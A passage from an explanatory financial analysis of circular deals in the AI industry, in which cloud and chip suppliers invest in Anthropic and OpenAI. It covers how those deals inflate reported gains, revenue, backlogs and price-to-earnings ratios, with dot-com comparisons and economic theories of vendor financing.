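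Outside investors also knew that Amazon and Google would keep funding Anthropic and supplying it with scarce chips, and that support raises the company's fair price. Amazon and Google's funding was substantial, but most of the money came from elsewhere. By mid-2026, they had put in about $31 billion, a little over a fifth of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised in total.

Suppliers played a much bigger part in OpenAI's early 2026 funding round, which raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, together about two-thirds of the total. Amazon paid $15 billion at first and must pay the other $35 billion once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares. In the same quarter, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion commitment to buy Amazon's cloud services.

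Other investors put in the remaining $42 billion of that round, far more cash than most startups ever raise. But it is harder to argue that the price would have been the same without the suppliers. Amazon accounts for its OpenAI shares under the same rule as its Anthropic preferred stock, so it will report another gain if OpenAI's next round sets a higher price.

### CMGI's gains in 1999

CMGI, an internet holding company in Massachusetts, is the closest parallel from the dot-com boom. It owned stakes in young internet companies such as the search site Lycos and the web-page host GeoCities. In the year to July 1999, CMGI's own operations lost money, but it reported a net profit of $476 million because of its investments.

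Under the rules of the time, CMGI could record a gain on a stake after an event such as an acquisition or a public share sale, but not after a new funding round alone. When Yahoo bought GeoCities with its own shares in 1999, CMGI exchanged its GeoCities stake for Yahoo stock and recorded a large gain, though it received no cash. It also recorded gains when companies it partly owned sold new shares to the public at high prices, much as Microsoft recorded a gain when OpenAI restructured.

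Some of CMGI's companies also bought from one another. NaviSite, CMGI's web-hosting business, got much of its early revenue from other companies in the group. CMGI funded those companies, and their spending helped NaviSite look ready for its stock-market listing in October 1999.

Public investors set the prices of Lycos, GeoCities and Yahoo shares and paid cash for them, so CMGI did no more than Amazon to create its own gains. But investors were overoptimistic about the whole industry, and a price set by outsiders only reflects what they believed at the time. In the year to July 2001, CMGI lost more than $5 billion, over ten times its 1999 profit.

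## What circular deals add to the market value of cloud and software companies

A circular deal can raise the supplier's share price in three ways. Investors may apply a multiple to the revenue from the deal, apply a multiple to profits that include mark-ups on the startup's shares, or treat the supplier's backlog (contracted sales it has yet to deliver) as a sign of future growth. Each of these can be reasonable, but investors make a mistake when they count the same deal in more than one way or treat sales that will stop in two years as permanent.

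### How $520 million comes to support $6 billion

In the running example, the cloud company spent $520 million to get a tenth of the startup. It records $400 million of revenue a year as the startup uses its credits, and other investors later value the startup at $20 billion. Suppose the cloud company's shareholders pay ten times annual sales. Then the revenue adds $4 billion to its market value and the stake adds $2 billion, so an outlay of $520 million supports $6 billion. (Ten is only an illustration.)

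The $4 billion is far too high, because the credits run out after two years. Even at list price, the gross profit over those two years is only $480 million, and the cloud company has already received it as shares. Adding the value of the sales to the value of the shares counts that profit twice.

If the startup is worth $20 billion, the cloud company has gained $2 billion minus $520 million, or $1.48 billion, before tax and dilution. The gain is $160 million if the startup is worth its cash-equivalent valuation of $6.8 billion.

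A shareholder might reply that the startup will keep buying after its credits run out. If it bought the same computing for $240 million a year in cash, those sales would be worth $2.4 billion at ten times annual sales, or $4.4 billion with the stake included.

But the startup's prospects now affect both parts of the sum, the cloud company's stake in the startup and its sales to it. This doesn't strictly count the same dollars twice, since the startup pays its computing bill before it earns a profit. Still, anyone who becomes more hopeful about the startup will raise both figures, and if it fails, both go to zero. High computing prices increase the cloud company's sales but reduce the startup's profit, and an optimist can easily assume high prices when valuing the sales and low prices when valuing the stake.

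Valuing the cloud company as a multiple of its profit can produce even more absurd numbers. When the startup's valuation doubles, the cloud company reports a $1 billion gain. At 20 times profit, that gain would add $20 billion to its market value, ten times what the whole stake is worth. Few people would deliberately value the gain this way, but someone looking for cheap shares may see that a company's price is a low multiple of its profit and not notice that half the profit was a one-time gain.

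A cloud company's backlog can affect its share price before the company records any of it as revenue. Microsoft defines its main backlog figure as unearned revenue plus amounts it will invoice and record as revenue later. Under a similar definition, $800 million of credits paid for in shares could enter the backlog on the day of the deal. Each dollar leaves the backlog when it becomes revenue, so an investor who values both the backlog now and the revenue next year counts the same sale twice.

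A backlog also leaves out the cost of delivering the orders. In Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure, revenue grew 30% in the year to June 2026 and the cost of that revenue grew 44%. Operating income still rose 28%, but margins shrank, which a shareholder who looked only at orders would have missed.

### What investors paid for barter revenue

Investors in the late 1990s relied heavily on revenue to value internet companies because most had no profits. In the sample Bowen and colleagues studied, 88% of quarterly results were losses. They quote a Washington Post article from April 2000 saying that a hot internet company might trade at 200 times its revenue, while an older company traded at 15 times its profit. At 200 times revenue, a swap of $10,000 in banner ads would add $2 million to a company's market value.

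In *The Value Relevance of Revenue for Internet Firms* (2002), accounting researcher Angela Davis tested whether investors priced revenue differently at companies that reported barter. She used each listed internet company's financial disclosures to identify which ones reported barter revenue or "grossed-up" revenue. A company grosses up its revenue when it sells something on another company's behalf and records the full price instead of its fee. Priceline, which sold airline tickets and hotel rooms, reported $152 million of revenue in one quarter but kept $18 million after paying its suppliers.

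Davis measured how share prices moved in the three days around each revenue announcement, and how closely market values followed revenue before and after the crash of April 2000. Share prices responded strongly to revenue, even after accounting for the profit news in the same announcements. Before the crash, investors paid a premium for revenue at companies that reported barter, but that premium disappeared afterward.

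Among companies that used barter or grossed-up revenue, investors valued revenue more highly when individuals followed the shares more closely. This suggests that individuals were worse than professionals at seeing through the accounting, though they may have been more enthusiastic about those companies.

The study compares companies that reported barter with companies that didn't, so it can't show what investors paid for a dollar of barter revenue. The two groups also differed in other ways that investors may have cared about, such as how many alliances they formed.

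Internet.com, which ran technology websites, excluded barter from its revenue because it could not otherwise have sold the ad space it traded. Its chief executive, Alan Meckler, said this hurt the company's shares because competitors that included barter appeared to be doing better, according to Tech Monitor. Meckler had an obvious reason to blame competitors' accounting for a low share price, but barter could add a lot to reported sales. At Deja.com, an online discussion site, it supplied a quarter of the year's $5 million revenue.

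### How much revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft publishes the clearest figure for a cloud company's dependence on one AI developer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licenses and Surface devices. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) puts the figure for the year to June 2026 at $24.1 billion.

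| | Year to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from OpenAI | $24.1 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Share of Microsoft's total revenue | 7% | 11% |
| Share of its cloud revenue | 11% | 16% |
| Compared with Azure revenue | 24% | 30% |

These percentages are based on Microsoft's cloud totals of $214.4 billion for the year (*Earnings Release FY26 Q4*) and $63.9 billion for the quarter (*FY27 Q1*). The last row probably overstates OpenAI's share of Azure, because the $10 billion includes a cut of OpenAI's revenue as well as payments for computing.

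OpenAI may account for an even larger share of Azure's growth, and investors pay high multiples for growth. Azure's revenue for the fiscal year was just over $100 billion, or about $25 billion a quarter, including about $6 billion from OpenAI. In the quarter to September, Azure's revenue was about $8 billion above its quarterly average, and the part from OpenAI was about $4 billion above its own average. So OpenAI may have supplied up to half of the increase.

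OpenAI's contribution to Microsoft's profit can only be estimated roughly. Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment had an operating margin of 41% last year. At that margin, OpenAI would have contributed about $4.1 billion, or 9%, of Microsoft's $45.9 billion operating income for the quarter. The true figure could be higher because Microsoft spends little to collect its share of OpenAI's revenue, or lower if OpenAI gets a big discount on computing.

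*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives a much more alarming estimate in its title. That percentage depends on what counts as AI revenue, since many Azure customers use AI alongside ordinary storage and databases. The 11% of total revenue is more useful for valuing the whole company.

Most of this revenue is not circular in the strict sense. Microsoft had committed $13 billion in total to OpenAI since 2019, and it earned $34.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the 15 months to September 2026. All of that investment would have covered only 38% of the revenue, and OpenAI had spent much of the money years before.

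The rest isn't necessarily all outside revenue, because OpenAI also raised money from Amazon and Nvidia, and Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft. Microsoft also had not yet collected some of the revenue in cash. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September, about nine weeks' worth of that revenue, up from $6 billion in June.

Amazon doesn't publish an equivalent figure for Anthropic, but Anthropic probably supplies between 6% and 21% of revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure that quarter was $9.86 billion, according to Sean, so it can't have supplied more than about 21% of AWS revenue. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic also buys a lot of computing from Google and others. Its minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11.0 billion a year, which would be 6%.

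AWS depends on Anthropic both as a customer and as the supplier of Claude, which AWS sells to other businesses. How much revenue those sales add depends partly on whether AWS records the full price or only a fee, the same choice Priceline faced.

Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google average about $16.5 billion a year, or about $4.1 billion a quarter, although Anthropic may not spend it evenly. This is the largest of its minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together average about $34 billion a year. At ten times sales, these purchases would support $340 billion of market value across the three companies. But the companies' own new investments could pay for only about a fifth of the purchases, and that fifth would support $68 billion of market value at the same multiple.

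### Two customers in the backlog

OpenAI and Anthropic make up a much larger part of the backlog than of current revenue. The table compares their announced commitments with the backlogs that Microsoft and Amazon reported for September 30, 2026.

| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Total backlog | $677 billion | About $578 billion |
| OpenAI's commitments | $250 billion | $138 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum | $44.9 billion | $110.0 billion |
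| Both as a share of backlog | 44% | 43% |

These shares are approximate. The table counts each commitment at its full size, but the companies have already delivered some of the computing, and part of what they announced may not yet qualify as backlog. Amazon signed another agreement with OpenAI in the third quarter, which could raise its share.

The recent growth in Microsoft's backlog seems to come from these two customers. The total rose by $233 billion, from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December. During those three months, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services and Anthropic $30 billion, so the backlog would have shrunk without them.

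By September 2026 Microsoft's backlog was 73% larger than a year before. Subtracting $250 billion for OpenAI and $44.9 billion for Anthropic leaves $382 billion, slightly less than the total a year earlier. Orders from other customers probably grew a little, because OpenAI has already used some of its $250 billion and subtracting the full amount removes too much. But a shareholder who took the 73% as evidence of broad demand would greatly overestimate how broad it was.

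The circular part of the backlog is much smaller than these shares. Amazon may invest up to $20 billion in Anthropic under their 2026 agreement and up to $50 billion in OpenAI. If both companies spent all of that money on AWS, Amazon would be funding $70 billion of its own backlog, or 12%. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and announced no new investment alongside OpenAI's $250 billion order, so it would be funding less than 1% of its backlog. Google's planned investment of up to $30 billion could cover a quarter of Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum.

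Anthropic must pay its contractual minimums even if it needs less computing, but the cloud companies earn the money only as they deliver that computing. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late. A multiple of current sales is a poor way to value revenue that may be seven years away and depends on unbuilt data centers.

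A large order can lower a supplier's share price. Oracle's shares fell 30% in one quarter because of worries about its five-year commitment to supply OpenAI, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. Investors doubted that Oracle could deliver the computing and that OpenAI could pay for it. They were worried about Oracle's dependence on one customer, which can be just as dangerous when the supplier hasn't invested in that customer.

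### Price-to-earnings ratios without mark-ups

A price-to-earnings ratio divides a company's market value by its net profit over the past year. A mark-up lowers the ratio by raising the profit. If mark-ups supply a fraction m of the year's profit after tax, the ratio without them is:

adjusted ratio = reported ratio / (1 − m)

In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), the American economist Dean Baker makes this adjustment for two companies. He puts Amazon's reported ratio at 21 and says it would be close to 40 on profits from operations. Alphabet's would rise from roughly 15 to 20. He is right that both ratios rise, but his figure for Amazon looks too high and his figure for Alphabet too low.

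For the ratio to rise from 21 to 40, mark-ups would have to be about 48% of Amazon's annual profit. They were about that share over the first nine months of 2026, but the ratio covers a full year, including the last quarter of 2025. If Amazon earned about $21 billion in that quarter, close to its profit in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and had no large gain on Anthropic, its annual profit would be $134.6 billion. The Anthropic gains of $51.4 billion after tax would be 38% of that, giving an adjusted ratio of 34. Using the higher estimate of the gains would add about one point.

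Baker removes $77 billion of gains from Alphabet's earnings, about a third of the year's total. Removing a third would raise a price-to-earnings ratio from 15 to 22.5, not 20. The $77 billion is also the gain from the second quarter alone. Adding the first quarter's gain and subtracting the third quarter's loss brings the gains to about $99 billion after tax. Baker's "one-third" implies annual earnings of about $231 billion, so mark-ups were 43% of earnings and the adjusted ratio is 26.

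Much of Alphabet's gain came from SpaceX, however, so removing only the gain on Anthropic better measures how much a circular deal affected the ratio. That second-quarter gain was probably between $29 billion and $73 billion before tax, and removing it would put the ratio between 17 and 20.

Microsoft's price-earnings ratio needs a much smaller correction. The company earned $19.16 a share over the four quarters to September 2026, or $18.04 without OpenAI, so removing OpenAI raises the ratio by 6%. A ratio of 25, for instance, would become 26.6. Nearly all the difference comes from the December quarter, when OpenAI's restructuring added $1.02 a share. OpenAI added nothing in the March quarter and seven cents a share in the June quarter.

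Microsoft's adjusted figure still includes its gains on Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts the Anthropic gain at $3.2 billion for the June quarter. Removing it too would raise the correction from 6% to about 8%, but the $3.2 billion figure may be unreliable because the same article's figure for OpenAI doesn't match Microsoft's.

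The distortion can be much bigger at a smaller software company. If Zoom recorded a $2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in a year when it otherwise earned $1 billion, its profit before tax would triple. At the same share price, a price-to-earnings ratio of 24 would fall to 8, even though its video-meeting business had not changed.

### A method for valuing the supplier

Removing the mark-ups from profit isn't enough, because the stake is still in the share price. A shareholder in Amazon owns part of a shop, part of a cloud business and part of Anthropic. Dividing the price of all three by the profits of the first two makes those two look more expensive than they are. A reader can correct for this, and for supplier-funded sales, in three steps:

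1. Subtract the mark-ups, after tax, from the last four quarters' profit.
2. Subtract the profit on sales that the supplier paid for with its own investments.
3. Subtract the current value of the stakes from the company's market value, then divide what is left by the adjusted profit.

As a formula, with M for market value, S for the stakes, E for reported profit, G for mark-ups after tax and R for the after-tax profit on supplier-funded sales:

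adjusted ratio = (M − S) / (E − G − R)

For Amazon, 21 times $134.6 billion gives a market value of about $2.83 trillion. Step 1 leaves $83.2 billion of profit.

Step 2 requires a guess, because nobody outside the companies can trace an investment to a particular cloud bill. Suppose Amazon invested $25 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI over the year and all of it came back to AWS, which keeps about 39% of its sales as operating income. That would produce $9.7 billion of profit, or about $7.7 billion after 20% tax. Subtracting this leaves $75.5 billion. This is close to the largest justifiable deduction. When computing is scarce, Amazon could have sold much of that capacity to someone else, so the right deduction may be nearly zero.

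For step 3, Anthropic's share price now gives a current value for the stake, but its May funding round is enough to show the method. Applying that round's price to everything Amazon held gives about $193 billion. The figure could be as low as $135 billion if Amazon's March estimate for its convertible notes had already included the rise. Taking the higher figure, plus $15 billion for OpenAI at cost, leaves $2.62 trillion for everything else. (A stricter version would also allow for the tax Amazon would owe if it sold.)

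The table does the same for Alphabet, valuing its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX at about $218 billion and assuming that the $10 billion Alphabet paid Anthropic this year came back as revenue with the same profit margin as AWS's.

| Price-to-earnings ratio | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, according to Baker | 21 | 15 |
| After removing mark-ups | 34 | 26 |
| After also removing supplier-funded sales | 37 | 27 |
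| After also taking the stakes out of market value | 35 | 25 |

Mark-ups affect the ratio far more than the other adjustments do. For Amazon, removing all the sales that its own money could have funded raises the ratio by only three points, and valuing the stake separately reverses most of that increase. If Amazon could have sold all that computing to other customers, the final ratio would be about 31.

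None of this shows that the shares are too expensive. A ratio of 35 may be fair for a company whose cloud sales grew 39% in a year, if that growth lasts. The adjusted profit still includes sales that Anthropic and OpenAI paid for with other investors' money, so it depends on that money as well as on Amazon's own spending.

Applying the method to the opening example gives a figure much lower than $6 billion. The method excludes the $1 billion gain and the $400 million of yearly sales, which leaves the cloud company's shareholders with a stake worth $2 billion that cost them $520 million.

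### Do investors already make these adjustments?

Many investors probably exclude the gains that cloud companies record when they mark up their stakes in AI developers. Amazon names Anthropic in its earnings releases when the gains are large, and Microsoft publishes its profit with and without OpenAI, so a professional analyst can remove the gains in a few minutes.

Amazon's low reported ratio is some evidence that investors make the correction. If they paid as much for a dollar of mark-up on Anthropic shares as for a dollar of ordinary profit, they would be valuing Amazon's shop and its fast-growing cloud business at only 21 times profit. They more likely pay between 30 and 40 times profit for the business and roughly a dollar for each dollar of Anthropic shares. The reported ratio then falls whenever Amazon reports a big gain, because the share price doesn't rise in proportion to profit.

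A rise in Amazon's shares last spring is only weak evidence against this. They rose more than 4% after the company reported first-quarter results that included a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic. But Anthropic's new valuation had been public since February, so investors could have predicted much of that gain. AWS sales had also grown 28%, which could explain the rise on its own.

Nvidia's fall in the autumn is some evidence that investors had not fully allowed for supplier-funded sales. In *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News*, Baker (2026) reports that by mid-November the company's market value was 30% below its October peak, and attributes much of the fall to the prospect that a new chief executive will be less willing to finance customers. The deals were already known, but Baker says their scale went further than most people had imagined, so investors may have underestimated them. Jensen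 Huang's sudden departure and doubts about Nvidia's sales to China hurt the shares at the same time, and it is not possible to say how much of the 30% fall each factor caused.

Even careful investors have little information about the revenue from circular deals. They can subtract a gain on Anthropic from Amazon's reported profit using its press release, but they can't tell whether Anthropic's purchases are closer to 6% or 21% of AWS revenue, or how much profit AWS makes on them.

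## The case for suppliers investing in their customers

Suppliers were funding their customers long before companies rented out computers. Most businesses buy some of their supplies on credit, and economists have wondered why, since lending is a bank's specialty. Burkart and Ellingsen (2004), in *In-Kind Finance*, cite research on firms that had used up their bank credit and were in effect borrowing from suppliers at more than 40% a year. This is puzzling because banks should have lent these firms more if they were good risks, and suppliers would be expected to refuse them if they were bad ones.

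### Goods are harder to misuse than cash

Burkart and Ellingsen's answer starts from these premises:

- The owner of a business can divert borrowed resources, which means using them in any way that doesn't serve the lenders, from theft to empire building.
- Goods are harder to divert than cash.
- A supplier automatically knows that the customer has bought the goods, while a bank would have to check.

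An owner will invest honestly as long as:

what the owner keeps by investing ≥ φ × (cash + β × goods)

Here φ is what a diverted dollar of cash is worth to the owner, and β is the value of diverted goods relative to diverted cash. β ranges from 0 for goods that are useless outside the project to nearly 1 for goods that are easy to sell.

In a made-up example, an owner has $10 million and a project that returns $1.30 for every dollar invested. Diverted cash is worth 50 cents on the dollar to the owner, and diverted goods are worth 10 cents. If we ignore interest, a bank can safely lend up to $40 million. The owner then invests $50 million, gets back $65 million, repays the bank and keeps $25 million, the same amount that diverting all the cash would bring. If the bank lent any more, the owner would do better by diverting the cash.

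Now a supplier delivers $20 million of goods on credit. This lets the bank raise its loan by $20 million, to $60 million, because the owner would get $37 million either way. Supplier credit increases bank lending only when a business is short of funds, because one that can already borrow all it needs just replaces bank credit with supplier credit.

### Do compute credits fit the theory?

Credits fit the first part of the theory well because a startup generally can't resell them, and Burkart and Ellingsen give services as an example of something hard to divert. A later study, *What You Sell is what You Lend?* (Burkart, Ellingsen and Giannetti, 2004), found that customers seemed to owe more to suppliers of services and specialized products than to those of standardized goods. A cloud company can also see how much computing a startup uses hour by hour, whereas the supplier in the model sees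 only the purchase.

But a founder can still divert credits, in this broad sense, by spending six months of computing on a prestigious model that nobody will buy. And if the startup would have bought the computing anyway, the credits free up cash that it can divert.

The theory also applies to businesses that can't borrow enough elsewhere. OpenAI may have been one in 2019, but Anthropic hardly is. According to Sean, it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. For a company with that much money, funding from suppliers mostly replaces funding from other sources.

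The deals' length is another problem. The model predicts that suppliers will lend for short periods, because their advantage ends once the customer has turned the goods into something easier to divert. A startup that has used its credits to train an AI model and sold access to it has ordinary cash. A cloud company that holds the startup's shares for ten years therefore has no special protection for most of that time.

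The case for investing in customers is weaker when a supplier provides cash tied to purchases than when it provides credits, because the customer receives money rather than the supplier's product. Paying in stages helps, as Amazon does by waiting for Anthropic to reach capacity milestones before making further payments.

Even where the theory fits, it explains only why a supplier would fund a customer. Suppliers in the model compete and sell at the market price, so it doesn't justify valuing credits at a list price that cash customers don't pay.

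### A discount repaid in shares

*Vendor Financing* (Brennan, Maksimovic and Zechner, 1988) considers a supplier with market power whose customers differ in what they can pay. If the supplier charges everyone the same price, it must either charge richer customers less than they would pay or lose the poorer ones. It can avoid this by keeping its list price high and offering cheap financing, which is worth most to customers who would struggle to borrow elsewhere. The poorer customers then in effect pay less.

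A share purchase with credits can do the same thing. Suppose an outside fund buys a tenth of the startup in the opening example for $680 million in cash. The startup spends $480 million of that on computing with a list price of $800 million, a 40% discount, and keeps the remaining $200 million.

The circular deal leaves the startup in the same position as a cash purchase at a 40% discount would, but the cloud company receives shares instead of $480 million in cash. The startup gets computing it couldn't have afforded at list price, and there is no published discount for the cloud company's other customers to ask for.

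This is a respectable reason for a circular deal, but it supports the critics' point about the valuation. If the deal is a hidden discount, the computing was never worth $800 million to the startup, so any valuation or revenue figure based on that sum is too high.

The theory only partly fits the AI market. Nvidia and the three big clouds have the market power a supplier needs to charge customers different prices. But the clouds already give large customers private discounts, so they don't need to hide a discount in a share purchase. A startup with no cash might still need to pay in shares. Founders are most willing to do that when they think their shares are overpriced, so the cloud company risks accepting shares that are worth less than they seem.

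### Scarce machines and long-lived buildings

The discount argument holds only if the cloud company has spare machines, but defenders of AI deals usually say that there are none. If another customer would pay the full $800 million, selling the same computing to the startup for $480 million costs the cloud company $320 million. So defenders can't justify a deal both as a discount and as a response to scarcity, at least not for the same machines at the same time.

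When computing is scarce, a startup may want a supplier that shares in its success. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's success depends on access to computing and that it plans to set up its own data centers. A stake may also make a cloud company more willing to supply a competitor. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, notes that all three companies sell models that compete with Claude. If Claude takes business from Google's Gemini, Google recovers some of the loss through its Anthropic shares.

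A minority stake does little to stop a supplier from overcharging, however. If a cloud company with a 10% stake adds $100 million to the startup's bill, it loses about $10 million on its shares and is still $90 million ahead. Having other suppliers probably protects Anthropic much better. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool, so it can shift work away from an expensive supplier. Its minimum commitments limit how much it can shift.

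Planning a data center raises a different difficulty because the building lasts for decades. A supplier that designs one around a single customer wants to know that the customer will still be there, but the customer may be unable to promise that because its own sales are uncertain. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for its computing.

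A supplier's investment can make such a promise more believable only if the customer couldn't otherwise afford to keep it. Anthropic had $146.7 billion available, including undrawn credit, which was about twice the $69.8 billion in commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026. The planning argument therefore applies better to OpenAI's site in Ohio, where Nvidia's guarantee may have persuaded lenders to finance buildings that they wouldn't have financed on OpenAI's promise alone.

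### Does the supplier know its customer better?

A cloud company sees a startup's usage grow before most investors do, so it may be unusually good at judging what the startup is worth. Burkart and Ellingsen are skeptical that such knowledge explains ordinary trade credit. If suppliers generally knew more than banks about their customers, they should be willing to lend those customers cash as well as goods, and they very rarely do. AI suppliers do invest cash, so the explanation fits them better than it fits suppliers who only sell goods on credit.

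There is little evidence that suppliers' knowledge of their customers helps them invest better. Amazon's $8.0 billion in Anthropic notes had grown about ninefold by March 2026. But Baird estimated that Zoom, which sells Anthropic no computing, had made roughly 40 to 80 times its money by January. Zoom invested in 2023, at a far lower valuation than Amazon's later investments, so the two returns aren't directly comparable. Still, Zoom's return shows that an investor could do very well out of Anthropic without seeing its cloud usage.

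Cape Fear Advisors compared how Amazon and Anthropic valued the same convertible notes on September 30. Amazon's figure worked out to about $79 a share and Anthropic's to about $71. The public paid $83 a share in November, so the supplier's estimate was closer, which is a small point in Amazon's favor. Some of the gap between the two estimates may reflect differences in how a lender and a borrower value the same debt.

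### Who pays in the end

All these arguments depend on the startup being able to sell something. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, separates the fear that the deals inflate revenue from the fear that they tie the fortunes of all the AI companies together. On revenue, Smith asks whether the deals are round trips or vendor financing. Smith adds that something a little like a round trip can happen legally and by accident, so revenue could be inflated even without a conspiracy.

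The AI deals differ from a round trip because money also comes in from customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up about 47% in three months. PitchBook (2026) described Anthropic's business before the listing as 80% enterprise, with more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. Some of those customers may be startups spending investors' money, as many of Yahoo's were, but large companies could presumably stop paying if they got nothing for it.

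The defense was weaker for OpenAI in 2025. It had real customers, but its revenue of about $13 billion (calculated as its costs minus its operating loss) didn't cover the nearly $17 billion in costs that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier.

Investors with no computing to sell have covered much of AI developers' funding shortfall. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering, after the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same time, at the same price of $83 each. They provided 22% of the new money, and their prices for chips and computing did not directly affect the share price.

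Morningstar concludes that circular chip deals are worth watching but not alarming. Its analysts don't expect Nvidia to use its influence to push chips onto OpenAI to meet a quarterly sales target, since such tricks usually end badly for chipmakers, but they think a material stake in OpenAI would make this more plausible. Nvidia later agreed to invest $30 billion, which is only about 3.5% of OpenAI at that round's valuation. Anthropic's suppliers have even less formal influence. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its nonvoting shares as primarily "strategic business partners".

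Morningstar considers Nvidia's relationship with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, more complicated. But Nvidia has agreed to buy any unused CoreWeave capacity through 2032, so it would eventually pay for any chips it forced on CoreWeave.

### Nvidia's reply to its critics

In November 2025 Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page memo rejecting comparisons with Lucent and with Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in separate entities. Nvidia was responding to an online newsletter and to Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008. Zitron quotes the memo at length in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*.

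Nvidia replied that it didn't use entities like Enron's to hide debt or inflate revenue. It said it had given one guarantee, worth at most $860 million, and had disclosed it. It also said it neither controlled the companies it invested in nor provided most of their financing. According to American Bazaar, Nvidia also said in the memo that these investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raised their money mostly from outsiders.

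Nvidia replied to the comparison with Lucent by saying that it didn't rely on vendor financing, in which customers typically pay over several years. Its customers took an average of 53 days to pay.

The 53-day figure is good evidence against the charge that Nvidia was lending customers the money for its chips, but not against the charge that it was investing in them. If Nvidia buys $1 billion of a startup's shares and the startup uses the money to pay for chips 53 days after delivery, the payment record shows no sign of a problem.

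Even Zitron, a harsh critic of the AI industry, agreed that Nvidia was quite different from Lucent because it had plenty of cash and its deals carried less risk. Burry compared Nvidia to Cisco: "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." Cisco sold real equipment during the telecom boom, so the comparison is about customers buying too much, not about fraud. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reported that Jim Chanos, another investor known for betting against companies, also had doubts about the memo.

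Parts of the memo are now out of date. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio buildings is up to $105 billion, more than 120 times the one in the memo. Nvidia also spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in nine months. That would be 17% of its revenue if all three quarters had been as good as the latest one, but sales were growing fast, so the true share was almost certainly higher. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) put the investments, financing and partnerships that Nvidia was considering in August at more than $750 billion, although only part of that would be Nvidia's own money at risk.

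### A test for outside money

Nvidia's claim that startups get most of their money from outsiders is one that a reader can check, at least roughly, for any startup that publishes accounts:

outside-money ratio = (outside revenue + cash from unrelated investors) / payments to supplier-investors

A supplier-investor is a company that both sells to the startup and owns part of it. The denominator also includes computing paid for with credits, valued at the price a cash buyer would pay. Suppose the startup in the opening example uses $240 million of computing a year at that price, earns $60 million from customers and has no other investors. Its ratio is 0.25, so it depends on the cloud company to fund three-quarters of its computing. A startup with a ratio above 1 could in principle pay all its supplier-investors without their help.

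Anthropic's filing doesn't split its payments by supplier, so the table counts its whole bill for computing and infrastructure. That makes the ratio too low, since some of the money goes to companies that own no Anthropic shares. The next-year column is based on the $69.8 billion of commitments and the assumption that revenue stays at its third-quarter pace.

Revenue is also hard to classify, because 48% of it came through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026. Most of the buyers there are presumably outsiders, but suppliers run the marketplaces, so the lower figures exclude those sales. These figures are also based on marketplaces' share of revenue staying at 48%.

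| | First half of 2026 | Year from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, without and with marketplaces | $8.5 billion to $16.3 billion | $35.3 billion to $67.8 billion |
| Cash from unrelated investors | Up to $60 billion | $91.6 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.0 billion | $69.8 billion |
| Ratio, revenue only | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Ratio, with investors' cash | Up to 7.6 to 8.5 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

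The $60 billion is the $65 billion May funding round minus Amazon's $5 billion. It is the most that outsiders could have invested in that round, because other suppliers may also have bought shares, but it leaves out outsiders' investments in February. The $91.6 billion is what Anthropic received from the public offering, excluding the seven suppliers' purchases.

Anthropic passes comfortably. Even without marketplace sales, its revenue nearly covered its computing bill in the first half of the year. The next year looks tighter, and Anthropic will need either continued growth or some of the money it raised in November. Its computing bill grew by about 77% in the third quarter, much faster than its revenue, so the ratio of revenue to computing bill, including marketplace sales, fell from about 2.1 to 1.7.

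The ratio doesn't measure whether Anthropic pays a fair price for computing, so a startup with a ratio of 5 could still have sold shares for overpriced credits. Cash raised in one year may have to last for several, so a single large funding round can make the result look better than it is. The ratio also leaves out salaries and other costs. The marketplace adjustment may also miss computing suppliers that buy Claude directly for their own products.

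The test also measures only how much the startup depends on its suppliers, so it can miss the risk to a supplier that depends on the startup. Anthropic could pass easily even if a cloud company was in serious trouble because it had built too many data centers for Anthropic.

### Are the outside investors independent?

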